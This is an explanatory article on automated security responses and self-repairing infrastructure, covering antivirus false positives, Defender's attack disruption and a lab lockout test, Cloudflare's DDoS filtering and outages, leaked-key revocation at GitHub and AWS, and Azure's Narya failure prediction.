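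The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) lists Kansas City's police department, about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island and the chipmaker Intel among the victims. The file came out during the American working day, so US companies that installed new definitions automatically were among the worst hit. McAfee said businesses were safe if they had left one scanning option off, as it was by default.

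McAfee said the false positive affected less than half of one percent of its business customers and a smaller share of consumers, but it refused to say how many machines were affected. Outside guesses went as high as 300,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. That is exactly half a percent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed to protect, so the guess may be McAfee's percentage converted into machines. That conversion is unreliable because a single customer can be a company with 20,000 computers, so half a percent of customers could own far more or far less than half a percent of the machines.

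McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment for letting the faulty file through. Starting a single Windows XP machine with the new file and the scanning option on would probably have exposed the fault, much as one test computer would have exposed CrowdStrike's in 2024. In *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* (Prince, 2010), John Pescatore, an analyst at the research company Gartner, advised customers either to try each file on their standard computer through one restart or to wait a few hours to see whether anyone else reported trouble. Another expert in the article pointed out that antivirus makers release several definition files a day and that customers who wait are exposed to the newest viruses.

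Quarantine is supposed to be easy to reverse, and in a narrow sense it was. McAfee released a small correction that suppressed the false detection, and users could then restore svchost.exe from quarantine, as Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains. But a computer without a network connection couldn't download the correction, so McAfee told customers to fetch its repair tool on a working computer and carry it over on portable media, which for most people meant a USB stick. BetaNews' *One very false positive* pointed out that this plan was flawed because svchost.exe also ran the services for USB.

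The chief executive of a computer forensics company estimated that each machine needed about 30 minutes of manual work. At that rate, repairing 300,000 machines would have taken 150,000 hours, or roughly 75 working years. McAfee offered to reimburse reasonable repair costs, but apparently not other losses from the outage, such as those from a hospital's cancelled appointments.

### Defender's deleted shortcuts, January 2023

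On 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender began deleting shortcuts, the small files that open a program when someone clicks its icon. A faulty update had changed a rule that stops macros, the small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows functions directly. According to *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), the fault affected customers who had installed one of four builds of Defender's definitions and had set the rule to block. It did not affect customers who ran the rule in audit mode.

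Deleting a shortcut leaves the program in place, so each error did little harm, but the errors were hard to reverse. Microsoft's corrected definitions stopped further deletions but did not restore the lost shortcuts. Microsoft then published a script that recreated missing shortcuts. According to gHacks' *Microsoft Script to restore (some) deleted Windows shortcuts after Defender ASR incident*, the script covered only 33 applications by default and restored their shortcuts to the Start menu but not the taskbar. Companies had to add their own specialised programs to the script by hand.

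Ten days after the deletions, Microsoft had reached version 5.0 of the script. By then, the script first checked Windows disk snapshots for any surviving copies of the original shortcuts. Woodgate said the steps worked for "a significant sub-set" of the affected applications but didn't say how many files were deleted or how many machines were affected.

McAfee's error did far more damage to each machine but left the original file in quarantine, whereas Defender kept no copies of the shortcuts it deleted. If it had quarantined them, one command could have restored them all.

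### False alarms in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, some employees at organisations that used Entra ID, Microsoft's online service for accounts and sign-ins, were locked out. Microsoft had discovered that it was mistakenly storing refresh tokens, which keep a user signed in, for a small percentage of users. It cancelled the tokens to protect those users, but this accidentally produced alerts that their passwords might have leaked, and Entra then treated their accounts as at risk.

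Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its writer lost access to Teams on a Saturday morning, traced the block through the sign-in and audit logs, and got back in by resetting the password. Microsoft's page for reporting service problems showed nothing, and its statement dated the false alerts to Sunday 20 April, the day after this block. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave customers differing explanations and that one administrator had about six blocked accounts. Users who could reset their own passwords recovered quickly, but it took longer for those who had to find an administrator over the Easter weekend.

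A year later, Defender mistakenly removed certificates that computers use to decide which websites and programs to trust. Criminals had obtained code-signing certificates, which confirm who made a program, from the certificate company DigiCert. DigiCert revoked 60 of them, and on 30 April 2026 Microsoft added a detection for malicious certificates to Defender. Underhill (2026) explains in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that the detection was too broad. It flagged legitimate DigiCert root certificates, the master certificates on which trust in many others depends, and Defender removed them from some machines. Notebookcheck counted two affected root certificates, both present on virtually every Windows computer.

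A later Defender update stopped the false detections and reportedly restored the missing certificates, according to SC Media. It came too late for some organisations, which had mistaken the alerts for a real infection and spent days reinstalling Windows and rebuilding entire systems.

In early September 2026, Safe Links, a feature of Microsoft Defender for Office 365 that checks web links, began classifying ordinary Google addresses as malicious, according to WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026). On 8 September, Batista's *Microsoft Defender está bloqueando links legítimos do Google como maliciosos* (2026) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the error and applied a fix. A block of this kind ends as soon as the classification changes.

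None of these errors came from attack disruption, so Microsoft's 99 percent figure doesn't cover them. But McAfee's file, the Entra alerts and the DigiCert detection all began as responses to real problems. A rule written in a hurry for a new threat has no track record, so its accuracy is hard to predict from the precision of older detectors.

### What independent tests leave out

Independent laboratories test antivirus products for false alarms. AV-Comparatives, in Austria, runs each product against a collection of clean files and counts how many harmless programs it flags. In March 2026, the counts ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, with Microsoft at 3, according to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026). The laboratory lowers a product's score if it has more than 10 false alarms, as nine of the 20 products did.

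These counts are useful for ranking products, but they aren't rates, because the results don't include the number of clean files. AV-Comparatives also warns that its test will seldom catch an error on a file that hundreds of thousands of people use, because antivirus makers usually keep lists of such files to leave alone and fix any mistake on one very quickly. McAfee's svchost.exe error was of this type, and a laboratory that tested the software a week earlier or later would have missed it. AV-Comparatives does argue that a rule which misfires on a rare file could later misfire on a common one, so a high count is still a warning.

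Several security tools can raise the same false alarm. In these results, 15 of the 20 products flagged the same harmless package, called Thinkgrinder. Some products share a detection engine, and AV-Comparatives complains that makers sometimes assume a file must be malicious because other makers' products detect it. Comparing alerts from several tools before acting, as Underhill advises companies to do, may therefore provide less independent confirmation than the number of tools suggests.

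Tests of business products are stricter about common software. To win approval in July 2026, a product needed zero false alarms on common business programs, according to AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026). SE Labs (2026), a British laboratory, found that false alarms weren't an issue for any product in its July test of business security software. The German laboratory AV-TEST also visits several hundred popular websites to see whether a product blocks any of them, according to its *Test Modules under Windows*.

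All of this concerns files and websites, whereas attack disruption is based on behaviour. A closer test is AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test* (2025), which ran 12 products through 50 attacks each and estimated what each would cost a company with 5,000 computers over five years, including the cost of blocking or reporting too much. Seven products had no such cost, two had a low one, two a moderate one and one a high one. Failing this part of the test added as much as $1.76 million a year to a product's estimated cost. That figure is weakly supported because AV-Comparatives based it on a 2015 survey estimate of what companies waste on inaccurate security warnings, adjusted for inflation.

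Kaspersky was one of the two with a moderate cost, although it had the fewest false alarms in the 2026 file test. The tests covered different products in different years, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that a company shouldn't choose a product for automatic response based on its false-alarm record in file tests. Microsoft wasn't among the ten companies named in the 2025 results, and the other two chose to stay anonymous.

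AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) describes a test that includes harmless work by administrators, the activity that automatic defences are most likely to misclassify as an attack. The laboratory runs every product in detection-only mode, so the test can show whether a product raises an alarm over this work but not whether it would have disabled the administrator's account.

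A more basic problem is that laboratory tests are too small to measure the error rate. To be 95 percent confident that a tool wrongly isolates no more than one laptop per million device-days, a laboratory would need around three million harmless device-days without an error. With 100 test computers, that would take more than 80 years. Only vendors and their largest customers see enough laptops to measure the rate directly, so outsiders will have to rely on vendors to publish their figures, ideally with an auditor to check how they decide what counts as a mistake.

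### When staff mistake the defence for the attack

Automatic containment can cause trouble even when it picks the right target. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the security training organisation SANS Institute, looks at how automated defences can disrupt the companies they protect. One of its examples is a real incident from spring 2025, which CSO Online summarises.

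An employee fell for a phishing message and typed a password into a malicious website. Defender detected this and within minutes disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several of the organisation's devices. The security analysts saw accounts and devices losing access one after another, concluded that an attacker was moving through the network, and called an emergency that drew in the organisation's security leadership. They learned only after further investigation that Defender's containment had caused the loss of access.

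By Microsoft's measure, this was a success because an attacker did have the employee's password. A count of false positives wouldn't include the harm from the false emergency. The organisations that reinstalled Windows after the DigiCert alerts made a similar mistake, although in their case the alerts themselves were false.

Defender tags the incident "Attack Disruption", places a yellow banner at the top of the incident's page, and can send an email when it acts. These labels help an analyst who starts from the incident page, but an analyst who starts from a help desk call or a device's own logs sees an employee who can't sign in and has to work out why. A message on the locked device naming Defender as the cause would reach more of the people who need to know, although it would also inform the attacker.

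### Eighteen accounts out of eighteen

Enriquez also tested whether an attacker could cause damage by deliberately triggering automatic containment. He built a test network with 18 user identities, acted as the attacker, and got Defender to disable all 18, including the local domain administrator. Nobody could use the domain after that.

Enriquez set up this small network for the purpose, so the result shows that such a lockout is possible, but not how likely one is at a company with thousands of accounts. Better precision wouldn't fix the weakness this test exposes, because Enriquez was acting as an attacker and a reviewer could reasonably mark all 18 decisions as correct. Each may have made sense for the account concerned, but together they shut down the network. According to Enriquez, automated defences of this kind don't consistently account for their effect on the whole system.

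In general terms, he recommends governance controls, safeguards that depend on how powerful an account is, and system-wide limits. One such limit could be a cap on the share of accounts that software may disable in an hour without a person's confirmation. A 20 percent cap would have stopped the software in his test after three accounts.

If an attacker has stolen more accounts than the cap allows the software to contain, they can keep using the rest until someone responds. At three in the morning in a company without a night shift, that could take five hours. The cap should probably depend on who is available to respond and on whether the software can fall back on a milder measure, such as blocking only new sessions.

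Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO Online that automatic response matters most to organisations with too few security staff. He also said that it needs careful tuning, because attackers can otherwise use it to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response to an attack. But organisations with too few security staff probably also lack the people to do that tuning.

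Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but a spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because even a few extra minutes can add to the damage in attacks that spread across several systems. The spokesperson said customers who want more control should exclude particular users, devices or internet addresses rather than opt out altogether, and that they can reverse any automatic action. However, Microsoft's own documentation advises against exclusions.

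Keeping the feature on is sensible for most companies, because attackers who steal passwords and encrypt files are a common and proven danger, and the deliberate lockout has so far been shown only in a laboratory. Customers are told they can reverse any action, but this requires that someone with the right permissions can still sign in. A company can ensure this by excluding one emergency administrator account from the feature, keeping its password offline and setting an alert for any use of the account.

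## How are hostile traffic and leaked credentials blocked automatically?

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with so much traffic that real users can't get through. The traffic usually comes from thousands of hijacked devices, which makes the attack "distributed", or DDoS for short. Some DDoS attacks end in less time than the 128 seconds Defender took to isolate one device at QNET. Cloudflare (2026) has recorded very large ones that lasted 35 seconds.

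Cloudflare says it carries and filters traffic for more than 20 percent of the web. Visitors connect to one of its data centres, which passes their requests on to the website, so Cloudflare can drop hostile traffic before it reaches the site.

### How a filter writes its own rule

To filter out hostile traffic, Cloudflare's servers first copy a small sample of all traffic and analyze it without slowing the traffic down, according to Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works*. The samples show where packets (the small units in which data crosses the internet) come from, where they are going and how fast they arrive. For web traffic, the software also checks how often the customer's own server returns errors, since frequent errors are a sign of attack.

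The software then looks for what the hostile packets have in common. If a flood comes from 100,000 hijacked cameras, the source address is nearly useless, because no single camera sends much. But the packets may all have the same odd header settings and go to the same port. *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) describes how Cloudflare's software generates many combinations of such traits, called fingerprints, and counts how many samples match each one. Counting alone would favour vague fingerprints, such as "any packet to this server", which matches every sample. The software therefore also tries to find a fingerprint that doesn't match normal traffic, using a method that is partly proprietary.

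When the matches pass a threshold, the software turns the best fingerprint into a rule that drops matching packets. Servers share their top fingerprints within the data centre and worldwide. For web traffic, a rule can also test visitors instead of blocking them, and the default action depends on the rule's confidence level. Detection and mitigation together take up to three seconds on average.

In May 2025 this process stopped an attack that peaked at 7.3 terabits per second, then the largest on record. The traffic came from more than 122,000 addresses and lasted 45 seconds. Yoachimik reports that no person intervened and that the attack didn't trigger an alert.

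The rule removes itself after the attack, when no more traffic matches it. But if its fingerprint is too broad and also matches a company's ordinary video calls, those calls could keep the rule in force until someone notices. Defender's containment of a user, by contrast, always ends within five days.

### Eight thousand attacks an hour

Cloudflare mitigated 18.2 million network attacks from July to September 2026, or about 8,200 an hour. It had counted 23.2 million in the first half of the year. Of the third-quarter network attacks, 96 percent ended in under 10 minutes and 98 percent stayed below one gigabit per second, though that rate is more than enough to overwhelm a server. Cloudflare also mitigated 14.4 trillion hostile web requests that quarter.

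Cloudflare argues that people can't intervene in attacks that last under 10 minutes, though an alert analyst might be able to respond to a nine-minute flood, if not to a 35-second burst. The number of attacks is a stronger argument for automatic blocking, because even the 4 percent that lasted longer come to about 330 an hour, far too many for staff to approve each response.

Cloudflare says it mitigated all 18.2 million attacks "autonomously". It doesn't report how many attacks got through or needed help from staff, so the share that software handled alone is unknown.

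Cloudflare's 2026 threat reports also give no figure for legitimate traffic dropped by mistake. In its documentation, Cloudflare advises customers who notice a false positive to make the rule less sensitive or switch it to a mode that only records matches while they find a better setting. Yoachimik warns that aggressive filtering can disrupt internet calls, online games and VPNs.

Precision, the share of blocked requests that are hostile, would be a poor substitute for that missing figure. Suppose an attacker sends a shop a million requests a second for five minutes, while real customers send 1,000 a second, and the rule wrongly blocks 2 percent of the customers' requests. The rule blocks 300 million hostile requests and 6,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is 99.998 percent even though one in 50 customer requests fails. Cloudflare would do better to publish the share of legitimate requests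 it blocks during attacks, which it could estimate from the visitors who go on to pass its tests.

### The bot file of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 began in a different automatic defence, its Bot Management service. The service uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. The model relies on a file of "features", the traits used to score requests. Bots change their behaviour quickly, so a database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network.

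At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database. Cloudflare (2025) says the query then picked up a second set of entries for the same features because it wasn't written to look in only one place. The file normally held about 60 features, and the servers had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed instead of rejecting the file. Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, so its published numbers aren't quite consistent.

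At first, the permissions change had reached only part of the database. Each run of the query could produce a good file or a bad one, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which doesn't run on its network, happened to go down at the same time.

They stopped the bad files at 14:24, manually put an older file into the distribution queue and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, shorter than the company's own timeline shows. Cloudflare says most of its core traffic stopped but doesn't give a percentage. The affected services included X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes, Cisco's internet monitoring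 business.

Some servers ran an older version of the software and didn't crash, but they gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked likely bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, who wouldn't appear in Cloudflare's graph of server errors. Many customers couldn't change their settings, because the login page depended on one of the failed services.

Even a tiny first ring would have caught this fault, because the bad file crashed the newer software as soon as it loaded.

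### The urgent change of 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To inspect more of each incoming request, engineers raised the amount of it that servers hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They released that change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

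Turning off the tool meant skipping a particular rule. Older code then tried to read the skipped rule's result, which did not exist, and failed (Cloudflare, 2025). The error had been there for years, but nobody had ever used the off switch on that type of rule. Websites that ran on the older software and used a standard set of Cloudflare's rules returned errors from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. Those customers account for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

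Engineers made both changes themselves, so the outage was not caused by a system acting without human approval. They rolled out the change that looked risky in stages, but not the one that looked harmless, which took the websites down. Cloudflare had begun work on staged rollouts for configuration after the November outage but hadn't finished.

### Staged rollouts for configuration

Before these outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes everywhere at once. CrowdStrike had also staged its software releases but not its content updates, which led to an outage in July 2024.

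By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that gives configuration changes a staged rollout with automatic rollback too. Cloudflare says this applies "in most cases", so some changes can presumably still reach the whole network at once. It hasn't said how long a change waits between stages, which matters for a bot file that is out of date after five minutes. Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare doesn't say how many faulty changes its system has stopped, but describes how the system would have handled the two earlier failures.

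Cloudflare also changed how its servers handle a bad file that reaches them. A server that can't read a new file should keep using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no good file, the service either lets traffic through with reduced checks (fails open) or stops it (fails closed), depending on which its engineers consider less harmful. Bot Management now fails open. Most shops would prefer an hour of traffic without bot scores to an hour offline, but a site selling concert tickets might prefer to fail closed.

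The improvement programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these by hand on request. Engineers wrote an automatic clean-up task to make removal safer. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion but left a value blank. The server treated the blank as a request for every block, and the task began deleting them all.

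An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, and websites that used them had become unreachable. The other three-quarters were untouched because the task worked through the list gradually, but at that pace the whole list would have taken only a little over three hours. Customers could restore many blocks themselves. About 300 had also lost their settings, and engineers didn't finish restoring those until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the outage at six hours and seven minutes, an hour more than their timeline shows.

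Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that halts changes when they come too fast or affect too many customers. It would work like a cap on how many accounts security software may disable in an hour, and it would have helped in this incident regardless of the bug.

### When a secret key ends up on GitHub

Programs sign in to online services with secret keys, also called tokens, much as people use passwords. A programmer may paste a key into code during testing, forget to remove it, and later publish the code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Anyone who finds the key can then use it.

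GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such leaks, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. The number of code changes grew by 43 percent, so leaks per change fell slightly. GitHub reported more than 39 million leaks across its site in 2024, while GitGuardian's figures imply about 21 million for that year. GitGuardian counts only leaks in public code, and GitHub doesn't say whether its total is limited in the same way.

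When revocation is left to owners, leaked secrets often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. The sample excludes secrets that no longer worked when GitGuardian first tested them, so it doesn't measure how many leaks automatic revocation had stopped.

GitHub automatically searches public code, comments and software packages for leaked keys, using patterns supplied by the companies that issue them. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* recommends keys with a distinctive prefix and a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the key. With a 32-bit checksum, a random string has about one chance in four billion of passing as a key. If a service needs two credentials together, GitHub raises an alert only when both appear in the same file.

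GitHub sends each match to the issuer in a digitally signed message, so the issuer can check that GitHub sent it. The issuer confirms that the key is real, then decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*. Hundreds of issuers take part. Buildkite, whose software builds and tests code, revokes the key at once, then notifies the owner and the organisation's administrators. Atlassian's *API tokens are revoked automatically when used in public spaces* describes a similar policy, although Atlassian does its own scanning.

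The issuer's check removes most of the false-positive problem found in antivirus software. In a 2023 comparison by researchers at North Carolina State University, GitHub's scanner had a precision of 75 percent, and the next best tool had 46 percent. This means a quarter of the GitHub scanner's reports were wrong, a rate that would be much too high for isolating laptops. It does little harm here because an issuer that can't find the reported string among its live keys has nothing to revoke. Most of the remaining mistakes involve keys that are real and public, but whose revocation may stop a system that nobody knew depended on them, such as a hospital's booking system.

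GitHub also automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in public code. Nobody can restore a revoked token, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, so the owner has to create a new one. Anyone can report a leaked GitHub token without signing in, and GitHub revokes it if it is valid. The risk of abuse is limited because the person reporting must have the token itself, and could do far more harm by using it than by having it revoked.

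GitHub allows more time when a leak is in private code. Staff who find a GitHub token there can report it for revocation, but GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) suggests first contacting the owner and replacing the token so that nothing breaks.

### AWS restricts the key and leaves it working

When AWS finds a customer's key in public, it attaches a quarantine policy that forbids certain actions, then opens a support case and notifies the customer. AWS says it does this to limit misuse without disabling the key, which could disrupt the systems that rely on it.

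Cloud consultant Tibor Hercz tested this in March 2023 by publishing a key on purpose. Hercz, in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, gives the times:

| Time | Event | Seconds since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33:12 | Hercz publishes the key on GitHub | 0 |
| 12:34:19 | AWS attaches the quarantine policy | 67 |
| 12:34:32 | A stranger's software starts using the key | 80 |
| 12:35:08 | AWS's warning email arrives | 116 |

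AWS quarantined the key 13 seconds before the stranger started using it, but the email came 36 seconds after the stranger had started. The stranger's requests failed because Hercz had given the key almost no permissions, not because of the quarantine. This is one test from more than three years ago, but it leaves little doubt that waiting for a person's approval would be too slow.

The policy Hercz received blocked actions such as starting servers, creating users and deleting stored files, but it didn't block reading those files. AWS has since widened the policy, as the security company Sysdig also noted. The version AWS last edited in March 2026 blocks reading files in AWS's main storage service and sending requests to AI models.

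The wider policy protects more data but is also more disruptive. A website that uses the leaked key to load product photos from storage can no longer load them, so for that customer the quarantine has become more like revocation. AWS still describes the policy as "not impacting the existing resources". The policy also leaves gaps, because it blocks only the actions it lists. For example, it doesn't list deleting existing servers, so a thief could still do that if the key's owner had permission to.

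AWS attaches the policy to the user who owns the key, so it also restricts that user's other keys. The policy stops the user from detaching it or deleting the leaked key, because otherwise a thief could lift the quarantine. An administrator with different credentials has to make those changes, and AWS tells customers to follow the steps in the support case before removing anything.

### Which mistake costs more?

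| Action | How it ends | What a mistake leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rule | It expires once matching traffic stops | Visitors who gave up, calls that dropped |
| Quarantine policy | An administrator detaches it | Work that failed in the meantime |
| Revocation | It can't be undone, so the owner creates a new key | Old copies of the key to replace everywhere |

Traffic rules and quarantine policies are reversible. Revoking a key is not, so recovery means replacing it, and how much work that takes depends on how many programs use the key and whether anyone has a list of them.

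Cloudflare's choice to act without approval is easy to defend, because waiting even a minute can let an attack succeed, while a wrong rule usually only causes failed connections that visitors can retry. The two big outages aren't evidence against filtering itself, since the damage in both came from how Cloudflare distributed a change. But nobody has published the error rate that customers are accepting.

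For leaked keys, both AWS and GitHub act at once, and the disagreement is over how much to block. Revoking the key makes sense if:

chance of abuse that quarantine would miss × harm from that abuse > extra cost of revocation

A shop that loses $2,000 an hour when its website is down would lose $14,000 if AWS revoked its key at 2 a.m. and nobody replaced it until 9 a.m. If quarantining the key would keep the website running and limit a thief to $5,000 of damage, quarantine would be the better choice even if abuse were certain. If the thief could still delete servers and do $1 million of damage, revocation would be better once the chance of that exceeded 1.4 percent.

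GitHub's choice fits this test fairly well. A stolen token may let a thief copy private code, which nobody can undo, or add malicious code to software that other people install. Those people had no part in the mistake, so it seems right that the owner should bear the inconvenience of replacing the token.

AWS's choice is harder to judge because its keys vary so much. Its policy began mainly as protection against fraud, such as a thief renting hundreds of servers at the customer's expense. Quarantine works well against fraud but less well against data theft and sabotage, as the growing list of blocked actions suggests. AWS knows what each key is allowed to do, so it could revoke the most dangerous ones and quarantine the rest. It could also disable a quarantined key if nobody answers the support case by a deadline, such as two days. GitGuardian's 64 percent suggests that many owners would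 never answer.

Customers can make revocation less disruptive by using short-lived keys. AWS recommends temporary credentials that it replaces automatically, and the tokens that GitHub's apps use on a person's behalf expire after eight hours by default. A program that already fetches a new key several times a day can usually recover when one is revoked, without anyone having to search for old copies.

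## How do cloud operators let software repair their servers?

Servers also break without an attacker or a bad update. Disks wear out, memory chips fail and programs freeze, and in a large data centre all of these happen every day. Google says in a history of its automation that thousands of machines eventually went into repair each day with no work from its reliability engineers. Technicians still replace broken parts, but software finds the faulty machine, takes it out of use and later returns it to service.

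### From restart to replacement

Microsoft has run its search engine on an automatic management system called Autopilot since 2004. Small programs called watchdogs test each computer and report "OK", "Warning" or "Error". If any watchdog reports "Error", Autopilot marks the computer as failed, as Isard explains in *Autopilot*, a 2007 paper. A "Warning" means that something unexpected but not fatal has happened, and it triggers no repair. Autopilot doesn't alert staff either, because Microsoft didn't want developers to rely on a person to deal with warnings.

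Autopilot chooses among four responses, based on the type of error and the computer's recent repair history:

| Response | When Autopilot uses it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | One application fault after days or weeks without errors | Nothing, if the fault passes |
| Restart | Errors keep returning | A few minutes, and anything held only in memory |
| Reinstall | Restarts haven't helped | Everything on the computer's disks |
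| Replace | Reinstalling hasn't helped, or a disk has failed outright | A new machine, and a wait of up to two weeks for a technician's next round |

After each repair, the computer goes on probation. It returns to normal use if it stays free of errors for long enough, and otherwise gets another repair. Restarting before reinstalling saves time on average if:

chance that a restart works × time to reinstall > time to restart

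If a restart takes 10 minutes and a reinstallation takes two hours, a restart is worth trying whenever it works more than about 8 percent of the time. This comparison counts only time, but reinstalling also erases the disks, which is another reason to restart first. Isard reports that some applications needed a chance to rescue data before Autopilot reformatted a machine. A restart can't fix a dead disk, so in that case Autopilot goes straight to replacement. In 2023, AWS replaced Datadog's disconnected machines without first trying a restart, which would have fixed them.

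Moving work to another server has no fixed place in this order. Microsoft's search engine kept spare copies of its data, so restarting one computer barely affected users. But a cloud server runs virtual machines, simulated computers that customers rent, and restarting it can interrupt every customer on it. Live migration avoids most of that interruption by copying a virtual machine's memory to another server while the machine keeps running, then pausing it briefly to transfer the last changes. In one case from Microsoft's *Improving Azure Virtual Machine resiliency with predictive ML and live migration*, software predicted a disk failure and began moving five virtual machines 11 minutes later, with pauses of 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. The disk failed a stress test about four hours later. Cloud operators therefore often prefer to move customers before repairing the server, but some virtual machines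 can't migrate this way, and a badly damaged server may fail before the move finishes.

### Facebook's automatic repairs

Facebook introduced Facebook Auto-Remediation (FBAR) in 2011. It grew out of scripts that one engineer wrote to fix small, repetitive outages. When a web server's disk fails, FBAR confirms the damage, takes the server out of service and requests a new disk. A technician swaps the disk and marks the server as repaired. FBAR checks the server and returns it to use.

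Facebook said FBAR managed more than half of its infrastructure and did the work of about 200 full-time administrators, with two engineers to maintain it. Facebook didn't explain how it calculated the 200 or say how often FBAR removed a healthy server.

By 2020, failures that FBAR couldn't fix went to a second program, which could upgrade low-level software or reinstall the machine. If that didn't work, they went to a technician. New hardware often failed in ways that no rule covered, so Facebook (2020) also trained a model on past repairs to suggest repairs for new failures. Each type of repair had its own confidence threshold, based on how serious a mistake would be. Meta (2021), formerly Facebook, described moving live traffic off a machine before most of the more invasive repairs. It also built a program that finds machines with no recent health report and checks them.

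### Acting before the server fails

Customers are offline while they wait for a crashed server to be repaired. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a server in Microsoft's Azure cloud that software gave a 70 percent chance of failing. Azure did not act on the prediction, and the server crashed 31 hours later with 17 virtual machines on it. Azure's software waited almost an hour before trying to restart the server. The restart failed, and the software recreated the virtual machines elsewhere 74 minutes after the crash.

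Microsoft built a system called Narya to act on such predictions, and it began running in June 2019. Narya collects signals from disks, processors, operating systems and the software that manages virtual machines. It applies 51 rules written by experts, one of which flags a server whose processor reports two internal errors within 30 days. Every hour, a machine-learning model also estimates each server's probability of failing in the next seven days and flags those above 50%. Half of the model's warnings came at least 2.4 days before the failure.

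Narya's precision was 79.5 percent, so about one in five of the servers it flagged was a false alarm. It predicted only about half of the failures it was meant to catch. Levy and colleagues call the 20.5 percent of false alarms a "false positive rate", but that term usually means the share of healthy servers that were flagged, which must have been far smaller.

Azure originally treated every flagged server the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines there, migrated the existing ones where it could, waited seven days, forced the rest to move, and sent the server for repair. If the prediction was wrong, the forced move interrupted customers needlessly. Narya can instead choose a milder plan, such as returning the server to normal use after the seven days, restarting its operating system while preserving the virtual machines, or doing nothing. Engineers define the possible plans in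 advance, and safety rules forbid some of them for certain faults.

### Testing repairs against each other on live servers

To find the best plan for each kind of fault, Narya runs experiments on servers in use. It assigns flagged servers to different plans at random and counts how often customers' virtual machines are interrupted afterwards. The measure is:

interruptions per 100 virtual machines a year = interruptions / (virtual machines × days) × 365 × 100

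Ten interruptions in 30 days among 1,000 virtual machines is a rate of about 12 per 100 machines a year. The count includes interruptions on servers that receive migrated machines, so moving interruptions to other servers can't lower a plan's count. Counting starts when Narya chooses the plan, so it includes failures that happen before a slow plan takes effect. A server that Narya flags again during an experiment gets the same plan as before.

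A count of successful repairs would be misleading, although much easier to produce. Suppose software restarts 1,000 flagged servers, 200 of which were never going to fail. If those 200 run normally for the next week, they count as successful repairs, even though the restarts only interrupted their customers. In a randomised experiment, each group contains roughly the same share of healthy servers, so they don't bias the comparison between plans. A firmware update or a busy week also affects both groups.

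The results contradicted the engineers' expectations in more than one experiment. One experiment involved an error that sometimes has a hardware cause and sometimes clears up by itself. The old plan for this error always ended in repair, but returning the servers to use instead led to significantly fewer interruptions within about two weeks. After Microsoft adopted the new plan everywhere, interruptions linked to the error fell by 50.3 percent.

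Another involved a disk controller error. Within a week, 85 percent of the servers that had it failed, so moving customers off them seemed the obvious response. But many failed before the moves finished, and the experiment at first found no significant benefit. After more than four months, it showed a reduction of about 28 percent, mostly because Azure had stopped placing new virtual machines on the failing servers. Engineers then tried a restart that preserves virtual machines. It had done well in a few offline tests, but it failed on all 51 servers because they didn't meet its preconditions.

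Across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by 26.2 percent compared with the old plans. Choosing the best plan every time would have reduced them by 35.4 percent. Both percentages cover only the hardware-related failures that Narya targeted, so the reduction in all interruptions was smaller. Microsoft keeps the underlying rates confidential, so readers can't tell how many customers benefited.

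The comparison also depends on what the old plan would have done. In July 2020, after a firmware change, one rule began flagging many healthy servers. The old plan would have handled these false alarms badly, so Narya's apparent advantage jumped. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure, reasoning that engineers would have fixed the old plan.

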